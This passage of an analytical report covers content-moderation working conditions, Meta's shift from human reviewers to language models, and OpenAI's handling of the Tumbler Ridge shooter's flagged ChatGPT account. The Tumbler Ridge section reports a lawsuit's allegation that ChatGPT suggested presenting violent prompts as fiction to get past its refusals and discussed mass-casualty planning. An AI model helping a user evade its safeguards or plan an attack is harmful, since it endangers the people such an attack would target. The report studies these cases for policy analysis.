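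Sama may no longer exist by the time the court decides. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had written to its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets. In April, it had announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after losing a later contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). If the moderators win and Sama has little money left, their compensation may depend on whether the final judgment also treats Meta as their employer.

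### Blurring, rotation and counseling

A protective measure has to be judged by its effect on decisions as well as on reviewers. Fully blurring a video would keep it from upsetting reviewers, but they couldn't tell whether it broke the rules.

Partial measures, such as showing images in greyscale, look better. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tried greyscale and blurring in a live review operation. Greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact of the work, but reviewers found a full blur difficult. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease let people reveal parts of a blurred image as needed. Their participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, were less affected by the images and were no slower or less accurate. Savio and colleagues likewise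 conclude from earlier trials that such changes can reduce negative feelings without making the work less efficient.

These results don't cover every kind of decision. Most images of nudity or violence are recognizable without color, so an average accuracy score may hide a loss on the few that are not. Greyscale would not have helped Meta tell whether the Al-Shifa Hospital video showed internal organs. Muting a video may hide a spoken threat, or the voice of the person filming as they condemn the attack. Reviewers therefore need to be able to turn the protections off. They also need time to use them, because under a tight quota people may choose whichever setting is fastest.

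Rotation moves reviewers between types of content so that the same people don't see the worst material every day. Spence and DeMarco recommend it, along with mandatory breaks, based on research in other high-exposure jobs. Their survey gives rotation some indirect support. Daily exposure was associated with 4.7 more points of distress than exposure less than monthly, and 4.5 more than weekly or monthly exposure, so the two less exposed groups had almost the same level of distress. If exposure causes the difference, moving people from daily to weekly exposure would help them a lot and do little harm to the colleagues who took over some of their work. Rotation might reduce accuracy, since each reviewer would have to know more of the rulebook, but neither recommendation includes a measurement of this.

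Cheerful breaks are less promising. Savio and colleagues describe a trial in which moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring pictures between tasks, and those with more than two years of experience reported higher stress afterward. The trial's researchers suspected that long exposure had reduced these moderators' capacity for compassion.

The evidence on counseling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress. The comparison can underestimate the benefit, because people who feel worse have more reason to seek help. Sixty percent of respondents said the services made them feel heard or valued, and 40% said the services improved their mental health.

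Almost a third of the moderators surveyed had never used the help available, and about as many had at least some concern about confidentiality. Moderators with these concerns were more distressed. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) reviews studies in which moderators avoided counselors because they feared traumatizing them or preferred to leave work at work. One contractor without adequate insurance had to ask full-time employees at the company for money to see her psychiatrist. In an earlier survey covered by the same review, talking to colleagues was associated with less distress, but using mental health services was not.

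If that relationship is causal, it is a problem for a workplace that measures every minute. Talking with a colleague may protect a reviewer after a bad video or improve a hard decision, but it also reduces the number of posts reviewed.

### What moderators want changed

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed the first union of content moderators in Africa. *The People Behind the Screens* (2025), published by the international federation UNI Global Union, calls for limits on exposure to traumatic material, an end to unrealistic quotas, and mental health support that continues for at least two years after a moderator leaves.

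The first two demands go further than the Scola settlement, which made each disturbing post easier to watch but let Facebook decide how many each reviewer saw. They would also cost more. In the earlier example, limiting each reviewer to 50 disturbing posts a day would double the staff needed after the new classifier arrived. Each reviewer would then have more time for ambiguous posts, so the limit could improve decisions as well as health. The demand for later support reflects a weakness of outsourcing, since symptoms may continue after the job ends, when benefits usually stop.

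A Spanish court has attributed a moderator's mental health condition to the job, according to Spence and DeMarco. In 2025 Telus, which moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 people after its contract ended. The main unions agreed to the terms. A smaller one, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). FIST called the layoffs retaliation, because more than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. The end of the contract would explain the layoffs without any retaliation, so FIST's case against Meta may depend on why the contract ended.

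Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators in Kenya are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. One of the moderators accuses the companies of intimidation and of dismissing people who did not conform. If that is true, it matters for escalation as well as for working conditions, because a reviewer who fears dismissal has little reason to tell a supervisor that a rule is producing wrong decisions.

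Kenya's president said in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, according to 35 tech workers who went to court to stop the resulting bill. The workers also claimed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group that supported the challenge, wants compensation for moderators and tighter regulation of outsourcing. According to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026), the group argues that injured workers can currently pursue only a contractor, not the company that benefited from their work.

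## Meta's replacement of reviewers with language models, 2025 to 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on the outsourcing firms that employ its front-line reviewers and more on language models. By June, according to the Financial Times, the models had taken over about half of the requests that would previously have gone to a person. Meta intends the change to last, whereas YouTube automated its removals in 2020 in response to an emergency and later brought reviewers back. Language models can follow written instructions, so they can take the written policy as an input, which older classifiers could not. The new systems might therefore eliminate some conflicts between policy and classifier.

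### From second opinion to first decision

Meta's replacement of reviewers with language models began as an effort to remove fewer posts. Meta was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. In January 2025, Zuckerberg promised that the filters would require more confidence, and the company said it had started using language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting. If a classifier and a language model both have to find a violation, the platform wrongly removes fewer posts but misses more violations, as happened with cross-check.

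Meta also turned off automated systems that made too many errors and raised the thresholds of others. It reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half by the end of March 2025, and in August it put the reduction at more than 75%. The digital rights group SMEX argues that the drop is partly a result of looking for fewer violations. For example, a platform that makes 1,000 removals, 15% of them wrong, can cut its mistakes by 75% by making only 250 removals at the same error rate.

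Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06% to 0.07% of views on Facebook at the end of 2024 to between 0.20% and 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). At different times, Meta has attributed increases to its work on reducing mistakes, changes in how reviewers label samples, and world events, so the effect of the higher thresholds alone is unknown.

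By May 2025 Meta was also using language models to shorten its review queues. It removed posts from the queue and left them up if a model was highly confident that they broke no rule. In the previous section's invented queue of 10,000 posts, suppose that a model clears 5,000 that would have taken reviewers 20 seconds each. The number of posts to review falls by half, but the working time falls by only 24%, from about 117 hours to 89, because the remaining posts include 2,000 ambiguous ones that take two minutes each and 1,000 disturbing ones that take 40 seconds each. If 1% of the cleared posts do break the rules, 50 violations stay up without anyone having read them.

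In both of these uses, the language model could only keep a post up. Meta's later plans also let models decide removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published that December, announced a transition to newer models over the next few years, with less human review in areas that are easy to automate. On March 19, Meta (2026) announced that it would reduce its use of outside vendors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said each system would take over only after consistently outperforming existing methods. People would still decide appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

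The Financial Times report in June suggested a faster pace. According to the summary in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had replaced half of all human review requests and would handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources expected this to save billions of dollars. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality.

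Summaries of that article give different dates for when the models reached half of requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) says 2026. Meta's own pages make 2026 more likely, since the company was still describing tests in December 2025 and wrote in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy the new systems. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* mentions a plan to replace 90% of Meta's content moderation, but the original figure applied only to certain types of content.

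### Giving the model the rule

Older classifiers never receive the policy itself. Training adjusts them until their scores fit the labels that reviewers have given to posts, so the policy affects the scores only through those labels. When Meta began to allow some hostage videos in October 2023, for example, reviewers had not yet labeled any posts under the new exception, so a classifier had no examples to learn it from.

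A platform can give a language model both the policy and a post, and ask it to decide whether the post breaks the policy and explain why. The platform can then add an exception by adding a paragraph to the policy. Meta says it trained its models on its Community Standards, but it has not said whether they also receive the relevant rule with each post. If they rely only on their training, a new exception still requires more training.

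Hoffman's old test for threats is an example of how policy text can help correct a classifier's errors. The classifier relied on violent words, so it scored "Sam, if you spoil the finale I will kill you" too high and the car park post too low. A language model with the test in its instructions can instead check whether a post includes at least three of time, place, method and target. It should find one in the first post and three in the second, and so judge both correctly.

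The breast cancer post from Brazil is another case that a language model might well handle better. Meta said its classifiers had few examples of genuine awareness posts to learn from. But the written exception is only a few words long, and a model that can apply it doesn't need thousands of examples.

Rules also leave things out. "Anna, dinner on Friday at six at the Italian place" specifies a person, a time and a place, so Hoffman's test, applied literally, would remove it. The test is meant for a reviewer who is already looking at a threat. A language model would probably recognize the dinner invitation as harmless, but only by using judgment that the rule does not spell out. On a less obvious post, two models with the same rule could disagree, and the text would not settle which was right.

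Sometimes the missing information is outside the post. The car park message could be a threat or an arrangement for a lift home, depending on what has happened between Sam and the sender. The writer of a slur may or may not belong to the group it refers to. Meta could give the model more context, such as the earlier conversation or the user's profile, which was the main clue in the Polish curtain case. But it would then have to decide how much private communication to process, and some of the relevant history will have happened off the platform.

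With images, a model that interprets the rule perfectly still has to determine what is in the picture. This was difficult even for people at Meta, who could not tell whether any internal organs were visible in the Al-Shifa Hospital video.

The frying-pan joke is harder because the model can fail by following its instructions. The post has all four details, so a model with only the ordinary rule should remove it. Meta could add the "spirit of the policy" allowance to the instructions, but that would give the model discretion on every post, which Meta has withheld from its front-line reviewers. The moderators in India who deleted pictures of kissing had a similarly open instruction. The model's use of that discretion would at least be easier to test than a reviewer's, since Meta could run the same thousand difficult posts through the model after every change.

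Two of the 2026 studies described earlier suggest that models may not do this well in practice. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* warns that a model may not treat a written rule as binding, and the model tested in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* was far too confident that comments were toxic. Meta clears posts from its queues when its models are highly confident, so it would need to check that they are not overconfident that posts are harmless.

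### What the models learn from reviewers

According to heise online, Meta's language models were also trained on human reviewers' decisions on appeals. These examples are valuable because a person has taken a second look at a disputed case.

Training a model on many reviewers' decisions can correct careless errors, but it can make shared ones worse. If reviewers wrongly remove one kind of permitted post 40% of the time, a model that learns to give the most common decision will leave all such posts up, and so outperform the reviewers. If they wrongly remove these posts 60% of the time, perhaps because the rule is confusing, the same model will remove all of them, including the 40% that reviewers would have left up.

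The labels also reflect the limits on reviewers' powers. Front-line reviewers have to mark the frying-pan joke as a violation, so the model learns that such jokes are violations. Specialists' decisions could correct this, but they are very few. From June 2024 to June 2025, Meta documented 44 decisions to keep up a post as newsworthy, 20 of them for politicians, so a model would have to learn when to apply the newsworthiness allowance mostly from its wording.

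As models make more of the first decisions, appeals are likely to supply a larger share of new human labels. Appeals are a skewed sample, partly because they include posts the model leaves up only if someone reports them and then contests the result. The selective sampling problem described earlier therefore remains. People who don't understand the appeals process, or don't expect it to work, also contribute no examples.

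Reviewers who handle appeals may not be independent of the model, either. If they can see its decision and a fluent explanation, they may agree too readily, especially under a quota. The next model would then learn from that agreement as if it were a separate human judgment. Meta could reduce this risk by hiding the model's answer from some reviewers and comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who saw it.

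The Financial Times reported that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models can apply the same policy differently, so switching models can change what stays on the platform even when the rules stay the same. Test results for one model also do not carry over to the other.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta's main evidence for the new systems was its statement to the Guardian in November 2026 that, on average, they make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content and find 10% more actual violations (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

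A hypothetical example shows what these percentages could mean. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 posts break the rules, and that human reviewers find 2,400 of them and wrongly remove 300 permitted posts. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the model finds 2,640 violations and wrongly removes 261 posts. The share of removals that are correct rises from 88.9% to 91.0%, and missed violations fall from 600 to 360. Changing a threshold could not reduce both kinds of error in this way.

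Meta's statement does not define a mistake or specify the test's languages, policies and number of posts. It also does not identify the people in the comparison. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing each system with the company's most experienced reviewers before deployment. Outperforming those reviewers would be impressive, but if the comparison was with contractors who have half a minute per post, the result might show only that the contractors need more time.

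The average also hides differences between policies. Meta reported that in early tests its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If solicitation made up a tenth of the violations that people find, a model that found twice as many there and 10% more overall would find no more than people do in the other areas combined. The real share is probably lower. In the European Union, solicitation accounted for about 3% of Facebook's removals in early 2025, and at that share the model would find 7% to 8% more elsewhere. In either case, the model could perform well below its average on some policies, or worse than human reviewers.

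Most of the other successes Meta described involved fraud. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Another detected a fake shop from its use of a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. In a broader test, the system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Software has an advantage in these cases because it can combine many small signals. The results provide little evidence of how well it handles satire, reclaimed slurs or graphic footage shared to condemn an attack.

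Languages can also get lost in an average. In this invented comparison, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes than people but twice as many in smaller languages:

| Wrongful removals | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | 420 |
| Other large languages | 300 | 250 |
| Small languages and dialects | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The 98% figure measures coverage, and a model can process a post in a dialect but misinterpret its humor. Meta has not published accuracy by language for these systems.

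Since late 2025, Meta has published its precision, which is the number of correct removals divided by the number of all removals. Meta estimates this by having people label a sample of the posts it has acted on (*Precision*, 2025). Sometimes two people label a post, and a third decides if they disagree. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%.

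Even at these percentages, Meta makes many errors. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Together that is about 573,000 a day, more than half of the million a day that the Oversight Board had calculated for illustration. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers would reduce only the errors that reviewers make, and automated systems already carry out most removals.

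Precision measures the combined work of classifiers, language models and people, so the rise on Instagram can't be credited to language models alone. It also doesn't count missed violations. A short failure may barely change a quarterly average. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period. If the number doubled for three days, the quarter's total would have risen by about 3%.

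The main measure of missed violations is prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10%–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07%–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. However, the company said in March that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Any violations that both the enforcing and measuring models miss will not appear in the figure. Part of the fall could also come from the new method. A sample labeled by people without help from either model would separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of the change in measurement.

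### What staff say

Meta employees described the change to the Guardian in much worse terms, and one called it "really a mess". They said that the AI systems had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said that teams were badly depleted, and one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

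The Financial Times had reported similar complaints in June. Some staff thought that the rollout was too fast, that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts, and that Meta lacked good enough measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, says the 8,000 jobs Meta cut in May 2026 included some on integrity teams, which work against abuse on the platforms. APC expects the worst effects in countries where hate speech and incitement can lead to violence, and where Meta's enforcement was already weak.

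This testimony can't establish the error rate. The employees are anonymous, they may mostly hear about cases that went wrong, and some have reason to worry about their own jobs. Meta has an interest in the opposite conclusion and has published only averages. Both accounts could also be true, because a model can make fewer mistakes than contractors on ordinary posts and more on the unusual ones that reach specialists.

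The missing teams are a separate problem that accuracy figures for the models would not show. One employee said that even people with contacts at Meta now struggle to reach someone who can help, especially with a highly nuanced case. The police cartoon stayed in its bank after 210 successful appeals because no one with the authority to remove it had acted. If Meta disbands the team that fixes such errors, they could last longer, even if the models make fewer of them.

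Meta responded that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules. The Oversight Board had called Meta's similar claim about cross-check misleading, because so few posts reached anyone who could apply the rules in full. The same objection applies to the language models unless they can apply the exceptions or pass posts that need them to a specialist.

### The legal minimum in the European Union

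Outside the European Union, Meta has promised human decisions only for certain serious matters, such as appeals over disabled accounts. Other appeals usually go to human reviewers, according to 凤凰网科技, but Meta could change that. Inside the EU, Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

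The rule covers complaints from people whose posts a platform has removed or demoted and from people whose reports it has rejected. It does not cover the first decision, so a language model may remove a post without human involvement. If the user complains, the platform may not do what Meta did with the Al-Shifa Hospital video, when a classifier's score led to both the removal and the rejection of the appeal.

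The word "supervision" is flexible, because the article sets no minimum time for each complaint and does not require the person to be able to apply every exception. A reviewer who opens the post, reads it and decides would clearly satisfy the rule. It is less clear whether a supervisor would satisfy it by approving a model's recommendations in batches after checking a few.

Even if a person reviewed every complaint, Meta would need few reviewers. In the first half of 2025, EU users made about 2.25 million complaints about removed posts on Facebook and 3.8 million about terminated accounts, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). At one minute each, about 70 people working eight-hour shifts every day could decide them all. The law would therefore allow Meta to cut its EU moderation staff far below the roughly 5,900 that the newsletter Shopifreaks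 (2026) reports for late August 2026, down from about 7,700 in March.

The complaints show how often a second look changes the result. In the first half of 2025, before most of the change to language models, Facebook restored 786,034 posts after complaints, or 35 for every 100 complaints. The rate varied widely by policy:

| Reason for removal | Share removed automatically | Complaints | Restored per 100 complaints |
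|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 41,393 | 94 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 396,344 | 55 |
| Dangerous individuals and organizations | 71% | 86,075 | 41 |
| Spam | 99% | 389,031 | 27 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 312,166 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 120,055 | 16 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 197,216 | 12 |

Some of the restored posts relate to complaints from earlier periods, so the last column is approximate. Complaints succeeded more often under policies enforced mostly by automation. One explanation is that the classifiers made more mistakes than people. Another is that whether a post is bullying is often debatable, and a second reviewer applying the same vague rule tends to confirm the first decision. If the second explanation is right, a low rate of reversals for bullying or hateful conduct is not evidence that the removals were correct, and a language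 model trained on those decisions would learn the same interpretations of the rules.

Another 1.94 million complaints came from people who had reported a post and disagreed with Meta's decision to leave it up. Facebook removed 190,252 posts as a result, about one for every 10 complaints. These reversals are especially useful for training because they reveal missed violations.

Restoration rates also varied by language. Of the posts that automation had acted on, Facebook later restored 5.9% in Slovenian, 10.7% in English, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. Meta cautions that some posts are restored for reasons other than error and that some errors never lead to a restoration. A low rate may mean that the classifier works well in a language or that fewer of its speakers complain. If Meta publishes the same figures for its language models, a large rise in any one language would support what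 the employees told the Guardian.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested about 165 million moderation decisions across all platforms in two years, and that platforms reversed around 30% of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents the nearly 50 million reversals as a success for users' rights. The reversals also mean that platforms got those decisions wrong or could not defend them, though some may have been matters of judgment.

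The Commission is less satisfied with Meta. In preliminary findings, which Meta can contest, it concluded that Facebook and Instagram do not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions, EUbusiness reports. It objected that users could not add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Letting them do so would be an easy way to get context that both reviewers and language models lack. The person who wrote the frying-pan post could explain that Sam is an old friend, and Sam could confirm it. Some users would lie, so an explanation alone could not decide the case, but it would give the reviewer something to check.

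## OpenAI's review of flagged ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's reviewers read flagged conversations between users and ChatGPT, whereas Meta's reviewers mostly judge posts that users have shared with other people. OpenAI's reviewers sometimes have to consider whether to tell the police about a conversation. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in Canada over conversations about gun violence but did not contact the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

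### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a tiered review process much like Meta's. Classifiers, language models, matching software and blocklists search for signs that a user is breaking the rules. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it for more detailed review. If a user's offense merits a ban, OpenAI disables the account and may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

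When a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate it more thoroughly and assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its statement doesn't list the criteria, so the public doesn't know how staff are supposed to decide whether a conversation meets that standard.

To ban a user, OpenAI has to find that a conversation broke its usage policies. Deciding whether to call the police requires predicting what the user will do, and much of the evidence for that is outside the conversation. A classifier can therefore correctly flag a violation without helping reviewers much in deciding whether to call the police.

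In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were "incensed" to learn that the company was scanning conversations and might call the police. After the shooting, critics complained that it had not called them.

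### The account that OpenAI banned

An automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

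OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers had considered both banning the account and referring the case. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning."

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, a police spokesman confirmed to the Associated Press (CGTN, 2026). After her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and shared that with the police too.

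Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the attack. In the letter that followed, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence. In April, chief executive Sam Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

Survivors and bereaved families sued OpenAI and Altman in California and had filed 37 claims by September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The government of British Columbia filed its own suit that month. OpenAI argued that the families' cases belonged in British Columbia because they concern its police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. The province's attorney general replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report,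 according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

In early December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company contrasted itself with a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI's own policy now extends beyond such cases, since staff may refer a user who has not named a target.

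Days earlier, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had refused to keep all the chat logs secret. She allowed redactions for guidance on making weapons and references to third parties, and postponed a decision on how to treat the complete logs. The court has not decided whether OpenAI is liable, and will hear the motion to dismiss on February 11, 2027.

The two sides still dispute important facts. The table draws on Bot Mutiny and on EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, which describes one widower's amended complaint.

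| Disputed point | Plaintiff's allegation | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to leaders | An investigations team recommended a referral, and the company rejected it twice | Reviewers did not identify credible and imminent planning |
| Reason for the decision | Concern for the company's reputation and valuation played a part | Those concerns played no part, and Altman was not involved |
| ChatGPT's behavior | It suggested presenting violent prompts as fiction and discussed mass-casualty planning | It refused more than 1,800 prompts and urged professional help more than 500 times |

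The two descriptions of the chatbot's behavior could both be true, because the 1,800 refusals don't show how ChatGPT answered her other prompts. The refusals may even weaken OpenAI's position on detection. If many of them were on the second account and concerned violence, they were a strong warning sign that did not lead OpenAI to find the account, but the reported total isn't broken down by account or subject.

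### Detection, the written test and its application

OpenAI detected the first account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. It did not detect the second account, even though it had a system for recognizing banned users who returned. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT sent its last message to the user on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". If that is right, the failure to find the second account may have mattered more than the decision in June, because by then the danger was imminent by any definition.

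The written test was a separate problem. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even someone who knew in June 2025 that it would happen could have judged the threat real but not imminent. Staff could therefore have applied the test correctly and still not called the police.

OpenAI has since changed how it applies the test. According to O'Leary, the criteria are now more flexible because a user might not discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. These details are similar to those in Facebook's old rule for threats. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. That is good evidence that the criteria affected the outcome, although the company would have found it hard to say anything else after the shooting.

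O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, which suggests it began before the attack. The letter doesn't mention a new review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned. Such a review might have led to a referral before February. Meta left a similar gap when it allowed hostage videos only in new posts.

Whether the leaders also applied the test badly depends on what their staff told them. If investigators reported a credible and imminent risk and the leaders disagreed, the dispute was about judgment. If investigators said the case fell short of the test but OpenAI should call the police anyway, it was closer to an exception conflict, which only the leaders could resolve. The written recommendation would help show which happened. *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reports that newly public court filings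 describe internal warnings, but the plaintiffs' account of them remains unproven.

If investigators and leaders must both agree to a referral, referrals become less likely, just as the extra reviews in cross-check made penalties less likely. OpenAI may want fewer referrals if it thinks unnecessary police visits do a lot of harm.

### The case for a lower threshold

The best argument for reporting more cases is that the police may know things OpenAI does not. The Journal reported that local officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The conversations might have looked like dark fantasies to OpenAI's reviewers, but officers who knew about the guns could have read them differently.

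That history also makes it harder to know what a referral would have achieved. The police already had reason to worry about her, and nobody has established what they would have done with the extra information or whether its effect would have lasted eight months. British Columbia may still be right in claiming that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy".

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. Many people write about violence because they are working on a crime novel or are angry with someone they would never hurt. A visit from armed officers can frighten such a person and endanger someone in a mental health crisis. People who fear a visit may also stop discussing violent thoughts or move to an unmonitored service. According to OpenAI, after ChatGPT's answers became more restrictive,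 Van Rootselaar wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

False alarms are hard to avoid because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom plan a serious attack in a given year. Its automated system flags 90 of the 100 and only one in 10,000 of the others. Even a system this accurate flags about 50,000 harmless people, so only one flagged user in 557 is planning an attack.

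Human reviewers then decide whom to refer. Under a strict policy, they refer 60% of the flagged planners and 0.5% of the other flagged users. Under a looser policy, they refer 80% of the planners and 4% of the others.

| Policy | Planners referred | Other users referred | Share of referrals that are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 54 | 250 | 18% |
| Looser | 72 | 2,000 | 3.5% |
| Refer everyone flagged | 90 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

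The looser policy reaches 18 more planners and sends the police to 1,750 more harmless people, or about 97 for each additional planner. No policy in the table reaches the ten planners the automated system never flagged.

Whether the looser policy is better depends on what happens after a referral. Suppose that one in ten referrals of a planner prevents an attack that would have killed one person. The 18 additional referrals of planners would then save an average of 1.8 lives a year. If more than about one in 970 of the additional false referrals led to a death, the looser policy would cause more deaths than it prevented. The distress and loss of privacy of the 1,750 people falsely referred also count against it. A company can justify more referrals if the police usually respond with a phone call or a mental health worker than if they usually send armed officers.

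OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). At that pace it would make over 800 a year. If the invented figure of 100 planners were right and OpenAI referred all of them, seven out of eight referrals would concern someone else. That fraction is not an estimate of OpenAI's error rate, because the real referrals may concern other dangers, such as threats against a partner.

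OpenAI gave no breakdown of the referrals. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company also gave no baseline. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the more flexible criteria increased referrals. OpenAI plans to start reporting regularly in early 2027. The reports would be much more useful if they included the number of users flagged and reviewed, and how often the police found a real danger.

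OpenAI already publishes regular totals for its child safety reports. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with roughly two police referrals a day for violence. The child safety reports mostly concern content that already exists, while a violence referral requires predicting what a person will do, so OpenAI has good reason to have people decide on violence referrals.

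When the evidence is weaker, a company can also act without calling the police. In October, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent conversations contained warning signs, and that it was working on automated ways to intervene earlier. It also planned to let the chatbot end conversations fixated on violence. Applying these measures to a harmless user by mistake does much less harm than a police visit, so a lower threshold is easier to defend. But the measures don't warn anyone outside the company, and a determined user can switch to another service.

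### Exemptions for verified users

Classifiers that block dangerous requests also block some legitimate ones. A security researcher and a criminal may both ask for code that exploits the same software flaw, and the request may not show which of them has permission to test the system. As with a reclaimed slur, the right answer depends partly on who the user is.

OpenAI addresses this by checking some users in advance. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, in a version for the earlier model GPT-5.5, describes three levels of access. Everyone gets the standard safeguards. Approved users get "more precise safeguards" for defensive work such as analyzing malware or checking code for weaknesses. A smaller group can use a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws). This last level has stronger identity checks and more account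 controls.

Verification helps because it lowers the share of criminals among the people asking. If 5% of people who ask for working attack code are criminals, answering 10,000 of them helps 500 criminals. If verification reduces the share to 0.1%, the same number of answers helps ten. A classifier that sees only the text has to treat verified and unverified users alike.

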